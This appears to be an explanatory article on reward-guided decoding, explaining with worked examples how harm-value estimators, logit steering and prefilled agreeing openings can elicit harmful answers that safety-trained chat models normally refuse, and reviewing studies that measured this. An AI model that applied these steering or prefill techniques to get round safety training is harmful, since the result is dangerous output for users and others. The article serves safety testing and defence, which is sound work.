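# Using reward models to find where a language model's safety responses break down

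## What is a decoding path, and what is a safety boundary?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A tester who sends such a request and gets a refusal has seen only one possible answer. The model also gave some probability to other answers, and a few of those may be harmful.

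Researchers look for those other answers with reward models, which are separate models that score text. A score for harmfulness can guide generation towards answers that the model usually refuses to give, and show how much guidance it takes to get them. The same mathematics, reversed, guides generation away from harm. Both uses require a little probability theory and a definition of "safety boundary", a phrase that can mean at least four different things.

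### The tree of possible answers

Language models work with a vocabulary of tokens, typically tens of thousands, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the part of the answer already written (the prefix), the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A selection rule then picks one token, which is added to the prefix, and the calculation repeats. Decoding means turning these probabilities into text. A decoding path is one sequence of tokens that the model could produce in answer to a prompt.

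All the paths together form a tree, which branches at every token. Suppose that the prompt asks for a drink to have on a cold afternoon and that every answer is two tokens long. With invented numbers, the whole tree fits in a small table:

| First token | Second token | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Hot (0.5) | chocolate (0.40) | 0.200 |
| Hot (0.5) | cider (0.35) | 0.175 |
| Hot (0.5) | milk (0.25) | 0.125 |
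| Black (0.4) | tea (0.9) | 0.360 |
| Black (0.4) | coffee (0.1) | 0.040 |
| Iced (0.1) | tea (0.7) | 0.070 |
| Iced (0.1) | coffee (0.3) | 0.030 |

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, so "Black tea" gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. For an answer of $T$ tokens the rule is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where each factor also depends on the prompt. The two iced drinks are poor suggestions for a cold day, and they can stand in for harmful answers. Together they hold a probability of 0.10.

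Products like these shrink quickly. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, imagines a model whose leading token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. The path made up only of leading tokens is then more probable than any other single path, and yet over ten steps its probability is 0.45 to the tenth power, or about one in 2,900. (The paper prints one in 5,900, which is a slip.)

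### From probabilities to text

The simplest selection rule is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. In the drinks tree it produces "Hot chocolate" (probability 0.20) and misses "Black tea", because "Black" came second at the first step. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that greedy choices are only locally optimal, though the rule remains in wide use. Greedy decoding appeals to testers because the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

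The alternative is sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, with each piece's length proportional to its token's probability. Sampling with no further adjustment reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, so one drink in ten would be iced. Long texts sampled this way tend to be incoherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traced the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, that together come up too often. If the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, an answer of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one token from it.

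Developers therefore usually adjust the probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature, written $T$, raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of the first tokens in the drinks tree go from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to roughly 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they become roughly 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. No positive temperature reduces the probability of "Iced" to zero.

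Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and discards the rest. With $k$ = 2, only "Hot" and "Black" remain, so the iced drinks are excluded. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. This set is larger when more continuations are plausible. At $p$ = 0.9, it contains only "Hot" and "Black", but raising $p$ to 0.95 adds the iced drinks.

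So whether a model can produce an unwanted answer can depend on a setting outside the model. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying language models, likewise states that its probability bounds apply to the distribution that the decoding settings define. A safety result applies to a model together with its settings, and small changes to the settings can change the result substantially.

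### One answer out of 10^20

Real decoding trees are enormous. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) consider top-k sampling with ten choices at each step and an answer of only 20 tokens, about a sentence. That gives 10^20 paths. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. Greedy decoding follows only one of these paths, but Lin and colleagues note that most evaluations of jailbreaks (methods of getting a safety-trained model to give answers that its training should prevent) use only greedy decoding.

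The size of the tree does not prove that anything is wrong with the model. Many of the paths are rewordings of one another, and most of the model's responses to a harmful request will be refusals. The total probability of the harmful paths is what matters, and a single greedy answer is almost useless for estimating it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) observes that a test that checks only the greedy answer reports zero risk if that answer is safe, even when the risk over several samples is considerable.

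If harmful answers have a total probability of $\rho$, the chance that $N$ independent samples include at least one is $1-(1-\rho)^N$. In the iced drinks example, where $\rho$ = 0.1, ten samples give a 65% chance. If a harmful answer comes up once in 10,000 times, a single sample will almost surely miss it, but 10,000 samples have a 63% chance of including it. Public chatbots get far more than 10,000 questions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, a million queries a day will lead to one harmful answer a day on average.

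### What safety training does to the tree

Developers begin with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and train it further on example answers written by people and on feedback about which of its own answers people prefer. For harmful requests, this training makes refusals more likely. A refusal is an answer that declines to give the help and often adds a short reason. Refusals can be very uniform. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two chat models on a set of harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and more than 96% of the answers opened with one of a few stock phrases.

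*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) describes safety training as typically suppressing unsafe behaviour without eliminating it. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so until top-k or top-p sampling removes some tokens, every possible text has some probability, including every harmful one. Without that truncation, any model could produce a harmful answer, so the useful questions are how probable the answer is and what it takes to elicit it.

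### Reward models, cost models and judges

Answering those questions requires a way to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. A refusal is usually safe but often unhelpful, so a single score for "good answer" mixes harmlessness with helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two by having crowdworkers rank pairs of answers to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once, independently, for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model (a reward model whose score measures harm) on the harmlessness rankings.

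Both learn from comparisons by way of a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If answer $a$ has score $R(a)$ and answer $b$ has score $R(b)$, the probability that people prefer $a$ is

$$\sigma\big(R(a)-R(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A 2-point lead means an answer is preferred 88% of the time. But comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so they can show that one answer is worse than another without showing whether either is safe. For the cost model, Dai and colleagues therefore also labeled each answer, calling it "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. These labels set the zero point of the cost scale, because training pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the division between reward and cost but applies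 the trade-off during generation, without changing the language model's weights.

A judge, by contrast, decides whether a finished answer in a test counts as harmful. It may be a classifier, a general-purpose language model or a person. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives one of five scores between 0 and 1, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. If they had chosen a threshold of 0.5, every failure rate would have stayed the same or gone up, with no change in any of the models.

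The same network can serve as both cost model and judge, because the names refer to roles. In either role, it scores finished answers. Steering also requires an estimate of the harm value, which is the probability that an answer will end up harmful given its prefix.

### Searching over prompts and searching over answers

Most attempts to break a model's refusals vary the prompt. The tester tries many wordings, by hand or with a program, and typically takes one answer to each. Hajra and colleagues call this input-space search and contrast it with output-space search, in which the tester keeps the prompt fixed and explores different answers to it. Reward-guided probing is an output-space search that uses scores to choose among continuations. It requires access to next-token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not display.

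Neither search can replace the other. When Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful queries in ordinary, non-adversarial ways, the estimated probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. Even a thorough search of the answers to one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of how the model answers the same request in slightly different words. Hajra and colleagues found that the two searches together covered more kinds of failure than either did alone.

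### Four meanings of "safety boundary"

In *Probing the Safety Response Boundary of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) look for the weak points of safety-trained models in decoding, leaving prompts and model weights unchanged. The safety response boundary is roughly the limit at which a model's answers stop being safe. This limit could be measured along several dimensions.

One is reach, meaning whether a harmful answer exists above some likelihood. In the drinks tree, with the threshold at 0.05, iced tea is within reach and iced coffee is not. A fixed threshold would not work for real answers, because any long answer has a tiny probability, so Lin and colleagues use a threshold that depends on length. They take the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of the answers that the model normally gives, multiply it by a factor that the tester chooses, and check whether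 any harmful answer of length $n$ has at least that probability. Finding one such answer shows that a harmful answer is within reach, but a search that finds none rules this out only if it covered every answer at or above the threshold.

Another candidate is the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues define query risk as the probability that a model, sampled normally, answers a particular prompt in a way the judge counts as harmful. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful paths, however small each may be. In the iced drinks example, the query risk is 0.10.

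Effort is how hard someone must push generation before the model gives a harmful answer. In the tree, greedy decoding switches to "Iced" once its weight is multiplied by more than five, so five measures the effort needed to change the output. Pushing a real model hard can also ruin its text. Wang and colleagues report that on some queries the output became unreadable before it became unsafe, and they take this as a sign that the model is safe on those queries. Effort could also be measured in samples or computing time, but figures in different units would not be comparable.

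Finally, position is the point in the answer where safety fails. In the drinks tree, everything depends on the first token, because an iced drink is certain after "Iced" and impossible after "Hot" or "Black". Qi and colleagues argue that real models are somewhat similar, because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way. It seems to be avoidable. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a training method for them that changes the probabilities throughout the text on safety-related requests.

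These measures can rank two models' safety differently. Suppose model A has a single harmful answer to some prompt, with a probability of 0.02, while model B has a thousand, each with a probability of 0.0001. If the threshold for reach is 0.001, A fails and B passes, but A has the lower query risk, at 2% compared with 10% for B.

Something similar happens with real models. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models with published weights. With one greedy answer per query, each model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries. With repeated sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen did, but the order reversed beyond about 1,000 samples per query. After 10,000 samples, Llama had produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the queries and Qwen to 63.9%. The likely explanation is that Qwen had more queries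 on which harmful answers were fairly frequent and Llama had more on which they were rare, since a few samples mostly catch common failures and thousands also catch rare ones. There would then be reason to prefer Llama if each query will be asked only a handful of times, but not if it will be asked ten thousand times.

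## How can a reward model judge and steer an unfinished answer?

A judge can count failures only after the model has finished its answers. Guiding generation requires a score for every candidate token at every step, when most of the answer is still unwritten.

A reward model that scores an unfinished answer as if it were complete can miss harm that is about to follow. Suppose a chatbot discusses novels and must not reveal how they end. The fragment "The murderer turns out to be" reveals nothing as a whole answer, so a low harm score would be correct, but as the beginning of an answer it suggests that a spoiler is coming. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on whole answers may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. The training comparisons constrain only the scores of finished answers, so two reward models that agree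 on those scores fit the data equally well even if they score fragments very differently. Collecting comparisons of fragments is hard because people struggle to say which of two half-written answers is better.

### The harm value of a prefix

What matters about a prefix is how the answer is likely to end. Let $r(y)$ be 1 if the finished answer $y$ counts as harmful and 0 if it does not. The harm value of a prefix is the average of this final score over all the ways in which the model itself might finish the answer, weighted by their probabilities:

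$$h(\text{prefix})=\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\mid y\text{ begins with the prefix}\big].$$

Because the score is either 0 or 1, this average is a probability. In the drinks tree, the harm value of "Iced" is 1 and that of "Hot" is 0. Before the first token, the harm value is 0.10, which equals the query risk because query risk is the harm value of an empty prefix.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derive this kind of average from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Every token gets a reward of zero except the marker that ends the answer, which gets the score of the whole text. The value of a prefix is then the average reward still to come. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use the safety value, which is one minus the harm value.

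Harm values at neighbouring points in the tree obey a simple rule, known as a Bellman equation. If $v$ runs over the possible next tokens,

$$h(\text{prefix})=\sum_v P(v\mid\text{prefix})\,h(\text{prefix}+v).$$

When the model samples normally, each token may raise or lower the harm value, but the average change is zero. Steering means choosing tokens to move the value in one direction.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a partial answer by its best possible completion instead of an average over completions. This makes sense when searching for the single highest-scoring answer. The equivalent for harm would be the worst possible completion, but that score would usually be uninformative. Unless top-k or top-p sampling has removed the harmful continuations, nearly every prefix has a harmful completion and would score 1. If only completions above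 a likelihood threshold counted, the score would show whether any sufficiently likely completion is harmful, whereas the average measures the probability of harm.

### Learning the harm value from finished answers

A tester can measure a harm value directly by letting the model finish the prefix many times and counting the harmful results. But if the harm value is 0.001, a thousand completions will contain only one harmful answer on average, and the tester would have to repeat the sampling for every candidate token at every step. Researchers therefore train an estimator, a neural network that predicts a prefix's harm value.

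The simplest training method labels every prefix of a complete answer with that answer's final score. Yang and Klein (2021) trained predictors this way in *FUDGE*, for harmless properties such as formality and rhyme. None of these labels is the true value of its prefix, but the network can still learn that value from many of them. Suppose one prefix occurs in 1,000 sampled answers, 100 of which go on to reveal the novel's ending. The prefix is labeled 1 a hundred times and 0 nine hundred times, so the network minimizes its squared error by predicting 0.10, which is the correct value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, such training converges to a point where training on the true values would also stop. Their result requires the answers to come from the model whose prefix values the network is meant to learn, because one model might reveal the ending after a prefix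 that another usually follows with a tactful change of subject.

The other standard method, temporal-difference learning, uses the Bellman equation. The training target for a prefix is the average of the network's own current predictions one token later, and only at the end of an answer is it the judge's score. Say that the network predicts 0.05 for some prefix, that three tokens can follow it with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and that the predictions after those tokens are 0.001, 0.10 and 0.60. The target is 0.0209, so training lowers the prediction from 0.05. Over many rounds, the scores of finished answers work their way back to earlier and earlier prefixes. This method can also learn from answers that the model did not write, because the model's own next-token probabilities enter through the average. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*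 (2024) uses TD($\lambda$), a version that blends targets from near and far ahead. (Its $\lambda$ is unrelated to the steering strength discussed below.)

Final scores are noisy labels because the same prefix can end well or badly. Temporal-difference targets vary less, but they are wrong for as long as the network's later predictions are wrong. When Mudgal and colleagues used the length of an answer as its reward, the estimator trained on final scores made much noisier predictions than the one trained by temporal differences. On a harder task, both estimators had to pick which of two finished answers people preferred, using pairs from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Both were right only about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that had supplied their training scores and 50% for guessing.

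An estimator can use a language model's hidden states instead of reading the text afresh. These are long lists of numbers that the model computes while it processes a prefix, and they contain a good deal of information about what it is likely to write. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from them, at each token, whether the finished answer would be safe. They sampled 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and had a language model judge whether each answer was safe. On a balanced sample of 280 answers they agreed with this judge 256 times, so some labels were probably wrong. Unsafe answers were rare, and the training gave them extra weight. That helps a classifier notice them but also tends to make it overestimate how likely they are, so it may be better at ranking prefixes than at measuring their risk. It also needs access to the model's internals, whereas Yang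 and Klein's method needed only the next-token probabilities.

### From harm values to new probabilities

A tester who has a harm value for every candidate token needs to raise the harm value while staying close to the model's own behaviour, which requires a measure of closeness. Always choosing the token with the highest value would be a poor way to probe the model, because it might produce text that the model would almost never write.

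The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $q$ is the altered one, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if any token has positive probability under $q$ but zero probability under $p$. At 0.5 nats, a token drawn from $q$ is, on geometric average, about 1.6 times as probable under $q$ as under $p$.

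Mudgal and colleagues choose the distribution $q$ that does best on the expected value minus a penalty for departing from $p$:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_v q(v)\,h(v)-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Here $h(v)$ is short for the harm value after adding token $v$, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. A large $\lambda$ makes departures cheap. The solution is

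$$q^*(v)=\frac{p(v)\,e^{\lambda h(v)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_v p(v)\,e^{\lambda h(v)}.$$

Each token's new probability is its old probability times a factor that grows with the token's harm value, divided by $Z$ so that the new probabilities add up to one.

The proof takes only a few lines. Substituting the formula for $q^*$ into the definition of the divergence gives, for any distribution $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\lambda\sum_v q(v)h(v)+\ln Z.$$

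Rearranging the quantity to be maximised gives $\big(\ln Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)\big)/\lambda$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $q$, the best $q$ minimises the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when $q=q^*$.

Einbinder and colleagues derive the same formula from a different starting point. They require the expected safety value to reach a fixed level at every step and find the smallest KL divergence that achieves this. The steering strength then varies from step to step and is zero wherever the model already meets the requirement.

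Steering away from harm means minimising the expected harm value plus the same kind of penalty. The solution has the same form, with $\lambda$ negative.

In practice, programs do this by adding to the model's raw scores, or logits. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding $\lambda h(v)$ to a token's logit multiplies its unscaled probability by $e^{\lambda h(v)}$, as the formula requires. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* sets out the same equivalence with log-probabilities, and Wang and colleagues add estimated costs to the logits of the leading candidates when they search for the safety response boundary. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so rewarding the safety value $1-h$ has the same effect as penalising $h$.

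### A worked example

The chatbot from the earlier example must not reveal a novel's ending. A reader has asked it whether the book is worth buying, and its next token can be A, B or C. After A, it will almost certainly talk about the writing style. B leads to the plot, and C leads to the last chapter. The table gives invented probabilities and harm values, and the results of steering in both directions.

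| Token | Original probability | Harm value | Probability at λ = 5 | Probability at λ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.948 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.051 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.001 |
| Risk of revealing the ending | 2.1% | | 17.7% | 0.7% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | | 0.52 nats | 0.02 nats |

The base risk is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.0209. At $\lambda=5$, C's factor is $e^{5\times0.60}=e^3$, or about 20, which raises its weight from 0.02 to 0.40. The weights of A and B become 0.905 and 0.132. Dividing each weight by their total, $Z=1.438$, gives the probabilities in the table. A token's probability rises only if its factor is greater than $Z$. B's factor is 1.65, not far above $Z$, so B gains very little even though its harm value is a hundred times A's.

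Increasing $\lambda$ further brings diminishing returns. Doubling it to 10 raises the risk to 53%, but also raises the KL divergence to 3.1 nats, about six times its previous level. If the tester steers only this one token, no value of $\lambda$ can raise the risk above 60%, the harm value of C.

Protection changes the model's behaviour much less than probing does in this example. At $\lambda=-5$ the risk falls by about two-thirds with a change of only 0.02 nats, because the model already strongly favours A and only a little probability has to move away from B and C. The calculations for probing and protection are identical apart from the sign of $\lambda$, so an estimator trained for protection can also be used for probing. The exponent also magnifies the estimator's errors. At $\lambda=5$, overestimating a harm value by 0.2 multiplies the token's weight by 2.7.

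### Steering with an ordinary reward model

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model trained on whole answers, without a value estimator. At each step, the method appends each of the language model's most probable next tokens to the existing text and scores the result with the reward model. It multiplies this reward by a weight $w$ and adds it to the language model's output for the token. It then either picks the token with the highest total or samples from a softmax over the totals.

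The most important difference from value-guided decoding is that the reward rates the fragment as though the answer stopped there, rather than estimating how the answer will end. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* criticises ARGS for this reason. It proposes training the reward model on partial answers as well, assuming that every prefix of the preferred answer is better than the matching prefix of the rejected one.

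The effect of adding the score also depends on what it is added to. If the "output" is a logit, the addition reweights the probabilities just as before. But Einbinder and colleagues describe ARGS as adding the score to the token's probability. In the novel example, if the harm values are the rewards and the token with the highest total is always chosen, adding to probabilities switches the choice from A to C when $w$ passes about 1.47. Adding to logits switches it when $\lambda$ passes about 6.4. If C had been a thousand times less likely, the first threshold would rise only to about 1.50, while the second would rise to about 17.9. So when the score is added to probabilities, how unlikely a token was has almost no effect beyond the initial restriction to the most probable candidates.

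In tests, ARGS improved on ordinary greedy decoding. When Khanov and colleagues applied it to a version of LLaMA-7B, a small language model, the average reward of its answers rose by 19.56%. An increase was to be expected, because the same reward model had guided the answers. As a separate check, they had GPT-4 compare answers to 300 prompts, and it rated the ARGS answer better than or equal to the greedy one in 64.33% of cases. Raising the weight $w$ improved the reward only up to a point, after which the reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole answer, a likely problem for a method that scores each fragment as if it were complete.

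### Steering a whole answer

The 17.7% in the worked example is the risk if the tester steers one token and then stops, because harm values describe what the model does without further steering. A tester who keeps steering will usually get a higher figure. The factor $e^{\lambda h}$ does not account for later steering, and Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token problem is more restrictive than the whole-answer problem developers normally solve when they train a model on a reward.

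In the whole-answer problem, the tester trades the expected final score against the KL divergence between complete distributions of answers. The solution resembles the earlier one:

$$q^*(y)\propto P(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

Einbinder and colleagues note that no one can compute this directly, since the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer.

A model can still sample from this distribution one token at a time with the right multipliers, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call twist functions in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their method assigns each complete answer $y$ a non-negative potential $\phi(y)$ and aims to produce answers in proportion to $P(y)\phi(y)$, where $P(y)$ is the model's probability of $y$. The optimal twist for a prefix is the average potential of the model's completions of that prefix. Multiplying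 each candidate token's probability by the optimal twist for the resulting prefix, then rescaling, at every step produces complete answers in exactly the desired proportions.

If the potential is the 0-or-1 harm score, the optimal twist is the harm value $h$ itself. If the potential is $e^{\lambda r(y)}$, the optimal twist is the average of $e^{\lambda r}$, which is $1-h+he^{\lambda}$. In the novel example with $\lambda=5$, the multipliers for A, B and C become 1.15, 15.7 and 89.4, instead of 1.005, 1.65 and 20.1. The next-token probabilities are then about 0.25, 0.31 and 0.44. If the tester steers this way to the end, 76% of the answers will reveal the ending, with a total KL divergence of 2.4 nats from the original model. The same $\lambda$ can therefore mean very different amounts of pressure in different methods, so comparing its values across papers is risky.

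As $\lambda$ grows, this rule approaches the oldest of the methods discussed here. Yang and Klein wanted to generate text with a chosen attribute, and Bayes' rule told them how:

$$P(v\mid\text{prefix, attribute})\propto P(v\mid\text{prefix})\,P(\text{attribute}\mid\text{prefix}+v).$$

If the attribute is "reveals the ending", the last factor is the harm value. The method multiplies by the probability itself and needs no $\lambda$. For A, B and C, it gives about 0.04, 0.38 and 0.57. If the harm values were exact at every step, every answer would reveal the ending, and these answers would appear in the same proportions as the ending-revealing answers the model gives on its own. Multiplying by $1-h$ instead would rule out such answers. Real predictors make mistakes, and Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most probable tokens at each step, so they warn that their method cannot guarantee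 the attribute.

The FUDGE poetry experiment shows the benefit of estimating how an unfinished text will turn out. Given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, GPT-2, an early language model, had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. On its own it never succeeded. A version with additional training on similar text succeeded 21% of the time, and guidance from FUDGE raised the rate to 44%. (Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45%, because the automatic checker was narrow.) In one case the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have fitted the sentence but come too early, and the guided model wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. A score for only the text so far would have given the model no particular reason to add "pretty".

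Zhao and colleagues connect these methods by pointing out that the value estimator in Controlled Decoding is a twist function and that FUDGE learns one by classification. They add sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a set of partial answers and extends each by one token at a time. It weights each partial answer by how its estimated prospects have changed, then copies the promising ones and drops some of the others. In one example, they steer toward positive book reviews. A review that starts badly may be dropped halfway through and replaced by copies of a better beginning. The weights also help estimate how probable the target answers are under the original model.

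### What guidance costs

Value-guided decoding needs an estimate for every candidate token, so the compute it uses depends on the number of candidates and the size of the estimator. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* compares it with best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If processing one token takes $m$ units of compute for the language model and $n$ for the estimator, guidance over $k$ candidates takes about $m+kn$ per token, and best-of-N takes about $N(m+n)$. With 20 candidates and an estimator that uses one-hundredth as much compute as the model, guidance takes 20% more compute than ordinary generation. Best-of-16 would take about 16 times as much as ordinary generation.

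Mudgal and colleagues found that token-by-token guidance improved helpfulness and harmlessness only slightly over the methods they compared it with. They did better by generating several blocks of tokens, keeping the one with the highest estimated value and repeating the process. When the goal was longer answers, choosing among six blocks at a time worked about as well as choosing among 50 complete answers. For helpfulness and harmlessness, picking the best of many complete answers still worked better. The formula for token-by-token steering is optimal only with the true values, and the estimates were right on just 63% of pairs of finished answers. When Mudgal and colleagues used the estimator on two other models in the same family without retraining it, block-by-block guidance performed about as well as best-of-K, the strongest of the alternatives.

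Guidance may not be necessary at every token. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) adds a gate that applies the value estimate at some steps and leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged at the others, on the grounds that only a few tokens strongly affect the final reward.

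## Where in an answer does refusal break down, and why?

In August 2024, Wang and colleagues published the study that gave this line of research its name. They trained an estimator of harm values, which they call a cost value model, and used it to steer three chat models: Vicuna-13B, LLaMA-2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. All three are open-weight models from 2023, so their failure rates don't indicate how often current chatbots fail. The study is still useful because the researchers tested refusals at three positions: the first tokens of an answer, the text after an opening that agrees to help, and the text after a refusal has begun.

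### Three models and three prompt formats

Wang and colleagues started with a public set of about 3,000 questions, used a classifier to discard the harmless ones, and had people check the 1,128 that remained. They then measured, with and without guidance, the percentage of answers that had concrete harmful content and the percentage that contained a refusal. For harmful content, a classifier labelled each answer and people reviewed the labels. Answers that agreed to help but then gave no help did not count. Refusals were identified from a list of typical phrases. Harmful content could count as concrete without being accurate. For example, one answer they present as a successful attack states how much a named person still owes on her mortgage, a figure that the model presumably made up.

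Each model received the questions in three prompt formats, which differ in the labels around the question and the answer.

| Model | Format | Harmful, unguided | Harmful, guided | Refusals, unguided | Refusals, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | A | 12.93% | 98.67% | 83.08% | 3.36% |
| Vicuna-13B | B | 60.73% | 96.63% | 17.47% | 0.00% |
| Vicuna-13B | C | 50.44% | 96.63% | 16.76% | 0.00% |
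| LLaMA-2-chat 7B | A | 0.88% | 1.06% | 99.12% | 86.52% |
| LLaMA-2-chat 7B | B | 6.56% | 28.10% | 84.22% | 21.72% |
| LLaMA-2-chat 7B | C | 19.94% | 39.18% | 50.09% | 22.16% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | A | 10.28% | 30.29% | 89.72% | 36.52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | B | 24.27% | 50.31% | 45.44% | 3.54% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | C | 57.67% | 68.14% | 22.59% | 3.37% |

A single number from this study can make guided decoding look either useless or overwhelming, depending on the model and answer format. The only harmful rate in the abstract is LLaMA-2's 39.18%, the highest of that model's three guided results. The abstract omits the 19.94% that LLaMA-2 reached in the same format without guidance. In format A, LLaMA-2's rate went from 0.88% to 1.06% with guidance, a difference of about two questions out of 1,128, which could easily be chance. Vicuna's rate in that format went from 12.93% to 98.67%.

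Two choices also make the method look a little better. Wang and colleagues trained each estimator on two different sets of answers and reported whichever did better. The 28.10% for LLaMA-2 in format B comes from stronger guidance than they describe in their set-up, and at the strength they describe, the rate was 22.85%.

### How much of the effect belongs to the format?

LLaMA-2's harmful rate rises by 38.3 percentage points from its safest condition (format A, no guidance) to its least safe (format C, with guidance). If the format changes first, it accounts for 19.1 points and guidance for the other 19.2. If guidance is added first, it accounts for 0.2 points and the format for 38.1. Neither split is the correct one, because the two effects depend on each other. Guidance barely changes the harmful rate in format A but raises it substantially in format C.

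The relative effects of format and guidance were different in the other models. With Mistral, changing the format increased harmful answers more than guidance did. Format C alone led to harmful answers to 57.67% of the questions, compared with 30.29% for guidance in format A. With Vicuna, guidance pushed the rate above 96% in every format, so the choice of format made little difference once guidance was on.

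Wang and colleagues do not explain why the format has such an effect. A likely reason is that developers teach a chat model to refuse in conversations with one particular layout, and a prompt in an unfamiliar layout looks more like ordinary text for the model to continue. Even without guidance, LLaMA-2's refusal rate fell from 99.12% in format A to 50.09% in format C. A measured safety boundary therefore depends on the prompt format as well as the model and its decoding settings, and a guided result can be compared fairly only with the unguided result in the same format.

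The table also shows that an answer that isn't a refusal is not always harmful. In format A, guidance lowered LLaMA-2's refusal rate by 12.6 percentage points but raised its rate of harmful answers by only 0.2 points. In format B, at least half of the guided answers were neither refusals nor concretely harmful. They may have been harmless replies, empty promises to help, refusals worded in ways the list of refusal phrases missed, or broken text. Wang and colleagues do not give a breakdown. A tester who counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a failure would have reported a failure rate of 78% for LLaMA-2 in format B, instead of 28%.

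People who read the harmful answers found that refusal usually broke down in the first few tokens. In one of LLaMA-2's answers, the most probable opening was a refusal, but an agreeing opening ranked eleventh, high enough for guidance to select it. With Vicuna, a single token at the start often determined the rest of the answer. LLaMA-2's harmful answers opened in more than 25 different ways, including with a number, a name and the bare answer to the question, so a filter that looked for a few agreeing phrases would have missed many of them.

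### After an agreeing opening, and after a refusal

In a second test, Wang and colleagues wrote the same agreeing opening for every answer and let the model continue. LLaMA-2 gave harmful answers to 10.27% of the questions without guidance and 28.35% with it. Vicuna gave harmful answers to 69.80% without guidance and 70.68% with it.

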